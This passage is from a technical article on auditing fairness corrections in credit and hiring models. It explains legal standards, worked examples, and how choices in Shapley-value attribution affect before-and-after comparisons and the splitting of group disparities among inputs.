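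The CFPB's 2026 rule removed the credit test, and the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. State laws may still support such claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Fourteen state attorneys general promised in guidance to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and employment, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. California's legislature passed a bill to step up its own enforcement, as Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*. In Europe the counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination, which does not necessarily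 require intent, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains. A lender that operates in several places may therefore need more than one list of legitimate inputs.

Calling an input legitimate also doesn't specify how much influence it may have. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that if a permitted input can have unlimited influence, a model can use it for redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods because of who lived there. The written expectation therefore needs a direction and a rough size for each input.

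### What each correction should do

The expected changes depend on where the correction acts. The table assumes that the correction works as designed.

| Correction | Protected attribute | Inputs associated with it | Unassociated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the attribute | Falls to zero | Gain influence in the direction of the attribute's old effect, if it had one | Little change |
| Reweighing, with the attribute still an input | Shrinks, or changes sign to offset the associated inputs | Little change | Little change |
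| Parity constraint on a group-blind model | Zero | Relevant ones lose influence; irrelevant ones gain it, in favor of the disadvantaged group | Little change in a linear model |
| Adversary that sees only the output of a group-blind model | Zero | As for a parity constraint | As for a parity constraint |
| Group thresholds | No change in the score; gains influence on the decision | No change in the score | No change in the score |

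Grabowicz and colleagues tested the first three corrections on simulated data with logistic models. In one simulation, the past decisions were discriminatory, giving equal weight to the protected attribute and two other inputs. When they dropped the attribute, the input correlated with it gained influence, and more so when the correlation was stronger. A parity constraint reduced that input's influence instead, and accuracy fell.

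Their other simulation resembles the hiring example. The past decisions were not discriminatory and depended on one input, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. Under the parity constraint, the model gave weight to an irrelevant input, and more weight as that input became a better proxy. This let the model rely more on the relevant input while still meeting the constraint. The reweighed model used the protected attribute itself to offset the difference between groups, which Grabowicz and colleagues call reverse discrimination. If the developer withholds the attribute, a reweighed model is likely to offset the difference through proxies instead.

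Complex models may show a less regular pattern. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that a parity constraint usually spread Shapley contributions over more inputs and occasionally reversed their sign. Its detailed explanations cover one randomly chosen case per setting, so they are more useful as illustrations than as measurements. Anderson and Visweswaran found that a correction could change the ranking of inputs more for some racial groups than for others, which is a reason to write a separate expectation for each group.

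The row for adversaries is an inference. An adversary that receives only the model's output fails when the output no longer reveals the group, which full parity also requires. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, the correction is closer to enforcing equalized odds, and relevant inputs should keep more of their influence.

For group thresholds, an auditor can calculate the expected attributions exactly. Take the lender with thresholds of 620 for group A and 600 for group B, and suppose the groups are the same size. The decision depends on the score minus the threshold, and the average threshold is 610. Group membership therefore contributes −10 points to that difference for everyone in group A and +10 for everyone in group B, while every other input contributes the same amount as before. If postcode's attribution to the score has changed, something other than the thresholds has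 been altered too.

### Two standards for judging a shift

The table describes what a correction will probably do, which may differ from what it should do. Grabowicz and colleagues hold that a correction should remove the protected attribute's influence and leave the influence of every other input unchanged. We can call this the preservation standard. Under the rival parity standard, any shift is acceptable if it closes the gap.

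The preservation standard builds on three definitions. All three use the controlled direct effect, the change in a decision when one input changes and the rest stay fixed.

- Direct discrimination is an effect of the protected attribute on the decision that the law forbids.
- Indirect discrimination is an effect of another input whose relationship with the protected attribute the law does not accept for this decision.
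- Induced discrimination starts from a process $U$ that has neither problem. A new process $Y$ induces discrimination if it changes the effect of an input associated with the protected attribute $z$, so that for some values

$$\mathrm{CDE}_U(x,x'\mid z)\neq\mathrm{CDE}_Y(x,x'\mid z)$$

In the loan example, $U$ is the rate that unbiased officers would set, $b-x_1$. Moving from a poor postcode ($x_2=-1$) to a wealthy one ($x_2=+1$) does not change that rate, but in the model that omits race it lowers the rate by 1.2 points. The definition covers changes in either direction, including those that help the disadvantaged group.

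To avoid inducing discrimination, Grabowicz and colleagues train a full model with the protected attribute included and then average it out. The result is a marginal interventional mixture:

$$\hat y_{\text{MIM}}(x)=\sum_z P(z)\,\hat y(x,z)$$

For each applicant, the lender computes the rate as if the applicant were White and again as if not, then averages the two, weighting each by that group's share of the population. For an applicant with a relative salary of 0.5, the full loan model gives $b-1.5$ if the applicant is White and $b+0.5$ otherwise. After averaging, everyone with that salary pays $b-0.5$, and the lender doesn't need to know the applicant's race.

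The proof that this preserves the other inputs' influence takes one line. If those inputs change from $x''$ to $x$, the output of the averaged model changes by

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\bigl[\hat y(x,z)-\hat y(x'',z)\bigr]$$

which is also the average effect of that change in the full model. The guarantee holds for averages across groups. If the full model gave salary a weight of 1.4 for White applicants and 0.6 for others, the averaged model would give it a weight of 1 for everybody.

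The table applies both standards to the two examples.

| Model | Gap between groups | Preservation standard | Parity standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, race dropped: $b-x_1-0.6x_2$ | 0.72 | Fails, because postcode gains influence | Fails |
| Loan, averaged: $b-x_1$ | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Hiring, averaged: $x_1$ | 1.0 | Passes | Fails |
| Hiring, parity constraint: $0.842x_1-0.526x_2$ | 0 | Fails, because merit and the sport change influence | Passes |
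| Hiring, correction using sex: $x_1-0.5z$ | 0 | Fails, because sex gains influence | Passes |

In the loan example, the standards give the same result because salary, the only input that should matter, is unrelated to race. In the hiring example, merit differs between the sexes and the baseline doesn't use sex, so averaging removes nothing and the whole gap of 1.0 remains.

Grabowicz and colleagues object that parity ignores business necessity, since the law allows some differences between groups. That is a good objection if the employer measures merit correctly, but if the measure understates women's ability, the preservation standard preserves that error.

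The preservation standard should also be checked against a full model trained only for the audit. To train one, the lender needs data on race or an estimate of it. A lender that may not use race probably has a baseline model that already omits it, with postcode at −0.6. The averaged model appears to break the standard when compared with that baseline, because postcode's influence has changed. Even a full model is a reliable guide to the unbiased process only under certain conditions. Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, prove that a version of averaging with weights chosen for accuracy minimizes error on fair data when the discrimination is additive, meaning that it shifts decisions by an amount that does not depend on the other inputs.

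### Inputs that carry past discrimination

Averaging removes only the influence the full model assigns to the protected attribute itself. Suppose the officers had never looked at race but had redlined, setting the rate at $b-x_1-x_2$. A full model would give race a weight of zero and postcode a weight of −1. Averaging would change nothing, and the gap would be 1.2 points.

Salary is a harder case because it looks legitimate. Let $x_1=s+z$, where $s$ is job-related skill, unrelated to race, and $z$ is the effect of discrimination by employers. The officers' rate of $b-x_1-z$ becomes $b-s-2z$, which gives a gap of 4 points. Averaging over race leaves $b-x_1$, or $b-s-z$. The gap is still 2 points, although race no longer influences the rate and salary's influence is unchanged.

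Grabowicz and colleagues reply that the lender should correct the salary first. The lender would model salary from skill and race, average over race to get $s$, and use $s$ in the loan model. The rate then becomes $b-s$, and the gap disappears. If the lender uses the uncorrected salary, Grabowicz and colleagues count the result as indirect discrimination.

The two-step correction discards the part of a person's salary that neither skill nor race explains. Take a non-White applicant with a skill of 0.5 who earns 0.3 more for other reasons. The recorded salary is 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.2, and averaging replaces it with 0.5. A refined version subtracts only the estimated effect of race from the recorded salary, which gives 0.8. But the lender must then know each applicant's race when it sets the rate, which US credit rules make difficult.

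Both versions depend on an estimate of skill that is free of discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest that the applicant's employer could supply a corrected salary, but an employer that underpaid someone has little reason to admit it. Sonna and Grastien face a similar problem. They want decisions to depend only on "aptitude," a relevant property that is independent of group. They assume that the mapping between aptitude and the inputs observed in each group is known, but someone still has to supply it.

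It's also doubtful that a lender should correct salary at all. People repay loans from what they actually earn, even when they are underpaid, so a corrected salary would probably predict repayment less well. The old credit commentary's example of a minimum income also supports using actual income. The argument for correction is stronger when an employer uses an applicant's previous salary as a sign of skill, because salary is a biased measure of the skill the employer cares about.

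For a lender that plans to use averaging and accepts actual salary as legitimate, the written expectation could look like this:

| Input | Class | Weight in the model now in use | Weight in the full model | Expected weight after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Protected | Not an input | −1 | Not an input |
| Postcode | Suspect | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Salary | Legitimate | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the attribution for postcode is still near −0.6 after the correction, the correction has failed. If the attribution for salary has moved to −0.5, the lender needs to explain why, even if the gap has closed.

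## Choosing how the attributions are computed

The lender's written expectation consists of weights, which anyone can read off a linear model. For a more complex model, an auditor has to compute attributions. Several kinds of Shapley value exist and can differ widely for the same model, so the auditor has to choose one kind and use it for both models.

### Interventional and conditional values

The Shapley formula given earlier fills in an applicant's unknown inputs from randomly drawn members of the population, ignoring any correlation with the known inputs. The results are called interventional Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values instead fill in the unknown inputs from people who match the applicant on the known ones, which preserves the correlations. If $x_S$ stands for the known inputs and $X_{\bar S}$ for the others, the two averages are

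$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

These agree when the inputs are independent, as income and postcode were in the earlier calculation, but can differ when the inputs are dependent. For example, suppose a simplified version of the employer's baseline hiring score is $f=x_1$, which uses merit, $x_1$, and ignores the sport, $x_2$. The two inputs are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant has $x_1=x_2=1$.

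| Known inputs | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Merit | 1 | 1 |
| Sport | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The averages differ only in the row where the sport alone is known. Merit drawn at random from the population averages 0, but among people with a sport value of 1 it averages 0.8. The interventional values are

$$\phi(x_1)=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0)\bigr]=1,\qquad \phi(x_2)=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0$$

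and the conditional values are

$$\phi(x_1)=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\bigr]=0.6,\qquad \phi(x_2)=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.4$$

Interventional values show which inputs the model uses, and this model does not use the sport. Conditional values show how much information each input carries about the output, and the sport carries a lot because it helps to predict merit.

### Which kind suits an audit

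*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that interventional values are the right ones for explaining a model. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. A higher income might lead someone to move to a new postcode, but a clerk could type in a higher income and leave the postcode alone, and then only the change in income could affect the output. In this sense the inputs cause the output, regardless of how the real characteristics affect one another. They conclude that the unknown inputs should keep their usual distribution, whatever the known inputs are. SHAP's original theory called for conditional values, which its software approximated with interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues think the theory should have called for interventional values.

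The main objection to interventional values is that they can depend on the model's outputs for impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contain nobody like this, so those outputs are guesses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious flaw. These outputs can also distort a comparison between models, because two models that agree about every real applicant may disagree about impossible ones and so get different attributions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a variant that stays closer to realistic combinations of features.

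The usual objection to conditional values is that they give credit to inputs the model does not use, as with the sport. A worse problem for a fairness audit is that they understate a model's switch from one input to a close substitute. Suppose a correction makes the employer's model switch entirely from merit to the sport, from $f=x_1$ to $f=x_2$. For the same applicant, the sport's interventional value rises from 0 to 1, but its conditional value rises only from 0.4 to 0.6. In general, the conditional value rises by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two inputs, so the switch is harder to detect when the substitute is better.

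Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their averages, in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking used interventional values than when it used conditional ones. This result is nearly guaranteed, because replacing an input with its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly the input's interventional value. In another test, the aim was to learn about biology, and the particular model didn't matter. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug than interventional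 values did.

Conditional values do have one special use in an audit, measuring the influence of an attribute that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index, which still got a conditional attribution because it correlated with the model's inputs. They suggest looking for hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute in the same way, though they acknowledge that simpler tests, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies. In the loan model that omits race, $b-x_1-0.6x_2$, race has an interventional value of zero but a conditional value of −0.18 points for every White applicant and +0.18 for everyone else.

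Interventional values are the better main measure for a before-and-after comparison, because the auditor wants to know whether the model has changed which inputs it uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also recommend them as the default for tabular data, with conditional values as a supplement when inputs are closely related. In a linear model, the earlier formula of weight times distance from the mean gives the interventional value even if the inputs are correlated, so the auditor can compare that value directly with the written expectation.

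Mixing the two kinds of values creates a false shift. If the auditor computed conditional values for the baseline and interventional values for the corrected model, the sport's attribution would appear to fall from 0.4 to 0 even though the score never changed. A software update could cause this mix-up. TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for models built from decision trees, offers interventional values and a "path-dependent" approximation of conditional ones. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases default to interventional values.

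*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) found that the path-dependent version gives highly biased estimates when inputs depend on one another. This version also takes its averages from the training records that reached each branch of a tree. If the software stores weighted counts of those records, reweighing the training data can change the attributions even where the predictions stay the same.

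Conditional values also depend on which inputs are in the calculation. Merit gets 0.6 when the sport is included and 1 when it isn't, while its interventional value is 1 either way. Suppose a correction deletes the sport from the employer's data, and the auditor explains each model using only that model's inputs. Conditional values would make merit seem to gain influence, although both models compute $f=x_1$. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the deleted input in the calculation.

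### Score, probability or decision

Many classifiers first compute the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no." They convert this to a probability and then compare it with a cutoff to reach a decision. An auditor can compute attributions for the log-odds, the probability, or the decision, and the results will differ.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases for a logistic model with two independent inputs, one of which had twice the influence of the other. The sign of an attribution differed between explanations of the log-odds and the probability in 6% of cases, and between explanations of the log-odds and the final decision in 22%. The most important input differed in about 4% and 7% of cases, respectively. The disagreement between log-odds and probability almost disappeared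 when the scores varied little, because the curve that converts one to the other is nearly straight over a short range.

A correction that does not change how a model uses postcode can still change postcode's attribution on the probability scale. Suppose the log-odds of approval are +1 for western addresses and −1 for eastern ones, with half the applicants in each area. The probabilities are 73% and 27%, so a western address has an attribution of 1 in log-odds, or 23 percentage points in probability. Now a correction raises everyone's log-odds by 2. The attribution in log-odds is still 1, but the probabilities become 95% and 73%, and the attribution in probability falls to 11 points. The address now makes less difference to the probability, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the correction had halved the weight on postcode.

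Attributions for the final decision are less stable because they jump at the cutoff. Two applicants with nearly identical inputs can have quite different attributions if they fall on opposite sides of it. A slight change to the model can also greatly change the attributions of applicants near the cutoff.

Kumar and Chandran advise explaining the output that the organization uses, so a lender should explain its decision to accept or reject an application. This makes sense for describing the effect on applicants, but log-odds are better for checking whether the model's weights changed. An auditor can report both, as long as each comparison uses the same output for the two models.

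### The reference sample

Software fills in unknown inputs from a reference sample, also called background data. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how much the choice of sample matters, using a model that adds up four inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a reference row of zeros, the attributions are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 rows of random values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both sets are correct. The second set is negative because the random rows average about 5 for each input, and all four inputs are below that.

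A correction that changes the training data can easily lead an auditor to change the reference sample as well. In the linear credit score, an eastern applicant had a postcode attribution of −15 when half the applicants lived in the east. Suppose the developer resamples the training data until 70% of the records come from the east, but the retrained model still subtracts 30 points for an eastern address. If the auditor uses each model's own training data as its reference sample, the attribution becomes −30 × (1 − 0.7) = −9. The attribution is smaller only because eastern addresses are more common in the new reference sample.

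The reference sample should match the comparison the auditor wants to make, as *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues. An auditor who wants to know why group B scores lower than group A could use only group A applicants as the reference. In the segregated town, 20% of group A applicants live in the east, so an eastern applicant's attribution would be −30 × (1 − 0.2) = −24. This choice is reasonable as long as the auditor uses the same reference sample for both models.

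The reference sample also has to be large enough to give stable attributions. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) used hospital records to measure how much attributions varied between reference samples of the same size. For age, the variance fell from 153 with 100 reference rows to 11 with 1,000. Using the same rows for both models is safer than drawing a new sample for each. *RelShap* (2026) reports a negligible difference between drawing the reference sample from the training data and from the full dataset, provided their distributions are similar.

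### Inputs that take several columns

Developers often convert a category into several yes-or-no columns, a format called one-hot encoding. Postcode might become one column for "east" and another for "west." A model can then divide postcode's influence between the columns in different ways without changing anyone's score.

Suppose the baseline credit score puts a weight of −30 on the east column and ignores the west column. The corrected model puts −15 on east and +15 on west, with the constant adjusted so that every score stays the same. Training methods that penalize large weights tend to produce this kind of split. An eastern applicant's attribution for the east column goes from −15 to −7.5, and the other −7.5 moves to the west column. An auditor who looked only at the east column would think the penalty had halved.

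In this linear model, adding the two columns' attributions gives the correct total of −15. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) adds attributions this way to measure the total effect of race. But Amoukou and colleagues proved that the sum is generally wrong for conditional values, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) says it is a common misconception that the sum is correct for interventional values. Each extra column is an extra player in the Shapley calculation. This changes the orders in which the inputs can appear, so it can also change the attributions of other inputs, such as income.

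The better method is to treat all the columns for a category as one input and reveal them together. Amoukou and colleagues showed that for conditional values this gives the same attributions as using the original, uncoded category. *groupShapley* (2021) applies the same approach to any group of inputs. An auditor could use it for several suspected proxies at once, such as name, postcode and university.

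The baseline and corrected models also need to use the same categories. Hwang and colleagues retrained models on US census data with age and race coded in different ways. Putting ages into ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in the ranking of inputs for some people. Merging White people with Black or Asian people into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. If a fairness correction requires exactly two racial groups, a developer might recode race for the corrected model but not for the baseline. Part of any change in the attribution of race would then come from the recoding. Retraining the baseline with the new categories would separate the effect of the recoding from that of the correction.

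### Randomized decisions and group membership

Some constraint methods, including the exponentiated gradient reduction that Anderson and Visweswaran used, produce a randomized classifier, which is a set of decision rules with a probability of using each one. For example, a lender might pick a rule at random for each applicant, using "approve all high earners" with probability 0.7 and "approve all western applicants" with probability 0.3. The same applicant could get a different decision on a second try.

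If an auditor happened to draw the income rule, postcode would have an attribution of zero, and if the auditor drew the postcode rule, income would. Drawing a new rule for each step of the calculation would give a noisy mixture. The solution is to explain the expected decision, which is the applicant's chance of approval:

$$f=0.7\times\text{high income}+0.3\times\text{western address}$$

If half the applicants have high incomes and half live in the west, a high earner from the west gets 0.35 from income and 0.15 from postcode. This output also matches the fairness test. Begley and colleagues point out that for randomized classifiers, the gap in expected decisions equals the ordinary demographic parity gap.

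The auditor then needs a comparable output from the baseline. A typical baseline estimates the probability of repayment, which differs from the chance of approval. With a cutoff of 50%, an applicant with an estimated 60% chance of repaying is certain to be approved. The auditor should convert the baseline's estimates into decisions, coded as 1 or 0, before comparing them with the randomized model. Otherwise part of the apparent shift will come from applying the cutoff.

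A different error can occur when a correction uses the protected attribute when making decisions. For example, the hiring correction $x_1-0.5z$ adds 0.5 to women's scores and subtracts 0.5 from men's. Suppose the program looks up each applicant's sex in a separate file, and the auditor gives SHAP only merit and the sport. Sex then keeps its true value throughout the calculation, so the adjustment becomes part of the average that the attributions start from. Merit and the sport get the same attributions as in the baseline, so the audit would show no change even though the correction has closed the whole gap between men and women. If the auditor includes sex as an input, sex gets an attribution of +0.5 for women and −0.5 for men.

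To average attributions by group, the auditor also needs a record of each person's group that is separate from the input. When Begley and colleagues fill in a random value for sex, they still count the person in his or her actual group. Otherwise, people would move between groups during the calculation.

### Other measures of influence

One alternative to Shapley values is the controlled direct effect of changing a single input, which Grabowicz and colleagues use to define induced discrimination. It is simpler, and it is zero for the sport when $f=x_1$. But it depends on the input values chosen. In the earlier model of income and postcode, moving from east to west raises the estimated probability of repayment by 0.4 for high earners but does not change it for low earners. A Shapley value averages over such cases, but it is harder to interpret.

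Gradients measure how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in an input. They are quick to compute for neural networks but can miss an input's influence where the output has leveled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. A correction that moved more people onto the flat part of such a curve would reduce the gradients even if the curve stayed the same. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slope along a path from a reference point to the input. In this example, a reference point of 0 gives 0.993, but the result depends on the reference point chosen.

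Counterfactual methods look for a change in the inputs that would reverse the decision. If the employer hires everyone whose merit is above 0.5, our applicant with a merit of 1 would lose the job if merit fell to 0.5 or below, while changing the sport would make no difference. This is useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change, but less useful for measuring an overall shift, since many different changes may reverse the same decision. Shapley values are additive, so an auditor can measure the shift by subtracting one model's attributions from the other's.

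Attribution methods can disagree even when each is applied correctly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings of inputs was below 0.5. An auditor can use several methods, but should apply each of them to both models.

### Settings that must match

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting attributions that covers many of the choices above. For a before-and-after audit, these settings must be identical for the baseline and corrected models:

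- The people whose results the auditor explains.
- The output, whether log-odds, probability or decision. If either model is randomized, this should be the expected decision for both.
- The kind of Shapley value, interventional or conditional, along with the algorithm and software version.
- The reference sample, including its rows and any weights on them.
- The list of inputs, including any that the correction dropped and the protected attribute if either model uses it.
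- The coding of each input and the grouping of columns.
- The number of random samples in the calculation and the random seeds.
- The form of the results, such as signed or absolute values. Percentage shares can mislead: if postcode's attribution falls from 6 to 2 and income's stays at 4, income's share rises from 40% to 67%.

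## Dividing the disparity and its correction among features

An attribution of −15 points for an eastern address describes one applicant, while a fairness test measures the gap between two groups. An auditor can connect the two by dividing the gap among the inputs, first for the baseline model and then for the corrected one. The difference between each input's two shares shows which inputs the correction used to close the gap.

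### Each input's part of the gap

The simplest method comes from Scott Lundberg, who co-developed SHAP. An article in the software's documentation, SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, describes how to average each input's attributions within each group and take the difference:

$$D(i)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(i)\mid A\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(i)\mid B\bigr]$$

Since each person's attributions sum to that person's output minus the population average, the average cancels in the subtraction, and the differences add up to the gap in mean output:

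$$\sum_i D(i)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid B]$$

The linear credit score adds 2 points per thousand dollars of income and subtracts 30 for an eastern address. The average postcode attribution is +9 in group A and −9 in group B, so postcode accounts for 18 points of the gap. If group A earns $54,000 on average and group B earns $46,000, income accounts for 2 × 8 = 16 points, and the whole gap is 34 points. In a linear model with interventional values, an input's part of the gap is always its weight times the difference between the groups' means for that input. The method works only with signed attributions.

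Begley and colleagues start from a different formula. They number the groups $a=0$ and $a=1$, write $p(a)$ for each group's share of the population, and explain this quantity instead of the model's output:

$$g_a(x)=f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

The sign depends on the person's actual group. The Shapley values of $g$, averaged over the population, sum to the demographic parity gap.

The result is the same as Lundberg's. For any one person, $g$ is just $f$ times a constant, so its Shapley values are those of $f$ times the same constant. Averaging over the population cancels the $p(a)$:

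$$\Phi(i)=\sum_a p(a)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(i)\mid a\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(i)\mid a=0\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(i)\mid a=1\bigr]$$

An auditor can therefore use ordinary SHAP software and subtract group averages.

Begley and colleagues also extend the method to other gaps. To divide the gap in true positive rates, the auditor averages attributions only over people with a positive true outcome. For the lender's approval decisions, the features' differences in mean attribution among people who would repay sum to the 20-point gap. A third version compares only people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as men and women who applied to the same department.

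### Biased inputs and biased records

The SHAP article tests the method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them women. A tree-based model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Men and women have the same true risk, so any gap between them comes from an error added to the simulation.

When the simulation lowered women's reported income by up to $30,000, the model rated women as riskier, and the method attributed the gap to reported income. The same pattern would appear if women really did earn less, so the method can't show whether an input is accurate.

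Errors in the training outcomes behave differently. Cutting women's recorded default rate from 40% to 30% produced no significant gap, because none of the four inputs was associated with sex and the model therefore could not learn the error. After the simulation added a "brand X purchase score" that correlated with sex, the model used it to predict lower risk for women. The whole gap was then attributed to that score, even though the score itself contained no measurement error.

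Two errors can also offset each other. With the brand X score still in the model, the simulation understated women's job history, which raised their predicted risk. The overall gap was then too small to measure, although dividing it among the features showed two substantial parts with opposite signs. Women who had not shopped at brand X lost points for their job history without an offsetting gain from the brand X score.

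To separate the two kinds of error, the article adds sex to the model's inputs. Brand X's share then moves to sex, so the error behind it was in the outcomes. Job history's share stays where it was because that error was in an input. The same logic applies to the loan model, where postcode's weight fell to zero once race was added.

### The correction as a model of its own

So far each division describes one model. The step that makes a before-and-after comparison work is that Shapley values are additive. Let $f$ be the baseline, $f'$ the corrected model, and $\delta=f'-f$ the difference between their outputs for the same person. For any set $S$ of known inputs, $v(S)$ is an average output, and the difference between two averages is the average difference:

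$$v_{f'}(S)-v_f(S)=v_\delta(S)$$

The Shapley formula adds and subtracts values of $v$ with fixed weights. The same relation therefore holds for the attributions:

$$\phi_{f'}(i)-\phi_f(i)=\phi_\delta(i)$$

Averaging within groups preserves linearity, so $D_{f'}(i)-D_f(i)=D_\delta(i)$. Subtracting the baseline's attributions from the corrected model's therefore gives the attributions of the correction. This works for trees and neural networks as well as linear models, and the correction need not exist as a separate program. It requires matching settings for the two models.

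In the hiring example, the baseline score is $x_1$ and the group-blind correction gives $0.842x_1-0.526x_2$. The correction is therefore $-0.158x_1-0.526x_2$. Men and women differ by 1.0 in mean merit and by 1.6 in the mean of the sport, which gives the following parts:

| Input | Baseline | Correction | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | 1.000 | −0.158 | 0.842 |
| Sport | 0 | −0.842 | −0.842 |
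| Whole gap | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0 |

About 84% of the reduction comes through the irrelevant input, the sport. Most of the original gap through merit remains, and the penalty on the sport cancels it. If the correction used sex openly, as in $x_1-0.5z$, merit's contribution to the gap would stay at 1.0 and sex would account for the whole reduction.

Each feature's part is easier to read in points than as a percentage. In the loan example, dropping race removed 2 points of disparity through race and added 0.72 through postcode, so race would account for 156% of the net reduction and postcode for −56%.

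### An income model before and after

Begley and colleagues built a correction as a separate model so that they could explain it directly. They trained a small neural network on the Adult income data, froze it, and trained a second network to adjust its output, using an adversary trained to predict sex from the adjusted output. They then divided the demographic parity gap among the input features separately for the original network, the adjustment and the corrected model.

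They also divided each model's accuracy among its inputs by explaining the probability that the model gives to each person's true outcome. These attributions sum to the model's expected accuracy minus the accuracy it would have if its predictions were shuffled among people. An auditor can then compare an input's contribution to accuracy with its contribution to the gap.

In the baseline, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input, and it was also a major source of the gap. The adjustment reduced the accuracy that came from sex, marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife), and these three inputs accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. Marital status still had an effect in the corrected model, but sex and relationship almost exactly offset the combined effects of marital status and the other inputs. As in the hiring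 example, this offsetting satisfies the parity standard but not the preservation standard.

Training the correction separately lowers accuracy only slightly. With the demographic parity gap capped at 0.02, the adjusted model was 83.1% accurate on the Adult data, compared with 83.2% for a new model trained with the same adversarial method. On the COMPAS data, the figures were 73.3% and 74.2%. The adjustment was also more stable. When Begley and colleagues capped the equalized odds gap on the Adult data at 0.01, the new model gave everyone the same prediction and was 75.4% accurate, while the adjusted model reached 83.5%. Freezing the baseline also helps an audit, because none of the shift in attributions can come from retraining it.

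Dividing the gap among features makes their other experiment, in which they suppressed the influence of sex, look worse for the developer. They trained the baseline for another 200 batches with a penalty on how much its outputs changed when they switched a person's sex. Dimanov and colleagues had already shown that a developer could use such a penalty to hide a model's dependence on a protected attribute. Test accuracy did not change. The part of the gap assigned to sex fell to zero, but the whole gap shrank by only 0.009, so the parts assigned to marital status, relationship and the other inputs must together have grown by all but 0.009 of what sex lost.

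Begley and colleagues conclude that a developer can't hide unfairness by manipulating the attribution for one feature, because the attributions must still add up to the disparity. This guarantee covers only the total, which the auditor could have measured without attributions. A developer could still move influence from a suspicious proxy to one that seems harmless. But if the attribution for sex vanishes while the disparity stays the same, the auditor knows to check the other features.

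### Equal averages can hide unequal scores

Lundberg's method compares averages, and two groups can have the same average score even when their scores are distributed very differently. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) define parity as both groups having the same whole distribution. They prove that parity in each input's attributions neither guarantees parity in the output nor follows from it.

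Parity in a model's output doesn't guarantee parity in its attributions. In the corrected hiring model, if the inputs are normally distributed within each sex, men's and women's scores have identical distributions. Yet the attributions for merit and the sport differ sharply between men and women, and these differences cancel.

For the other direction, Mougan and colleagues use a score of $x_1-x_2$. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. One group consists of everyone whose two inputs match, and the other group is everyone else. We can add a rule that approves people with a score above 0.5:

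| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Group | Score | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Matched | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | Matched | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | Unmatched | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Unmatched | −1 | No |

Each input, taken alone, has the same distribution in both groups, and so do its attributions. Lundberg's method assigns zero to both inputs, which is correct because both groups have a mean score of 0. Yet the rule approves half of the unmatched group and nobody in the matched group.

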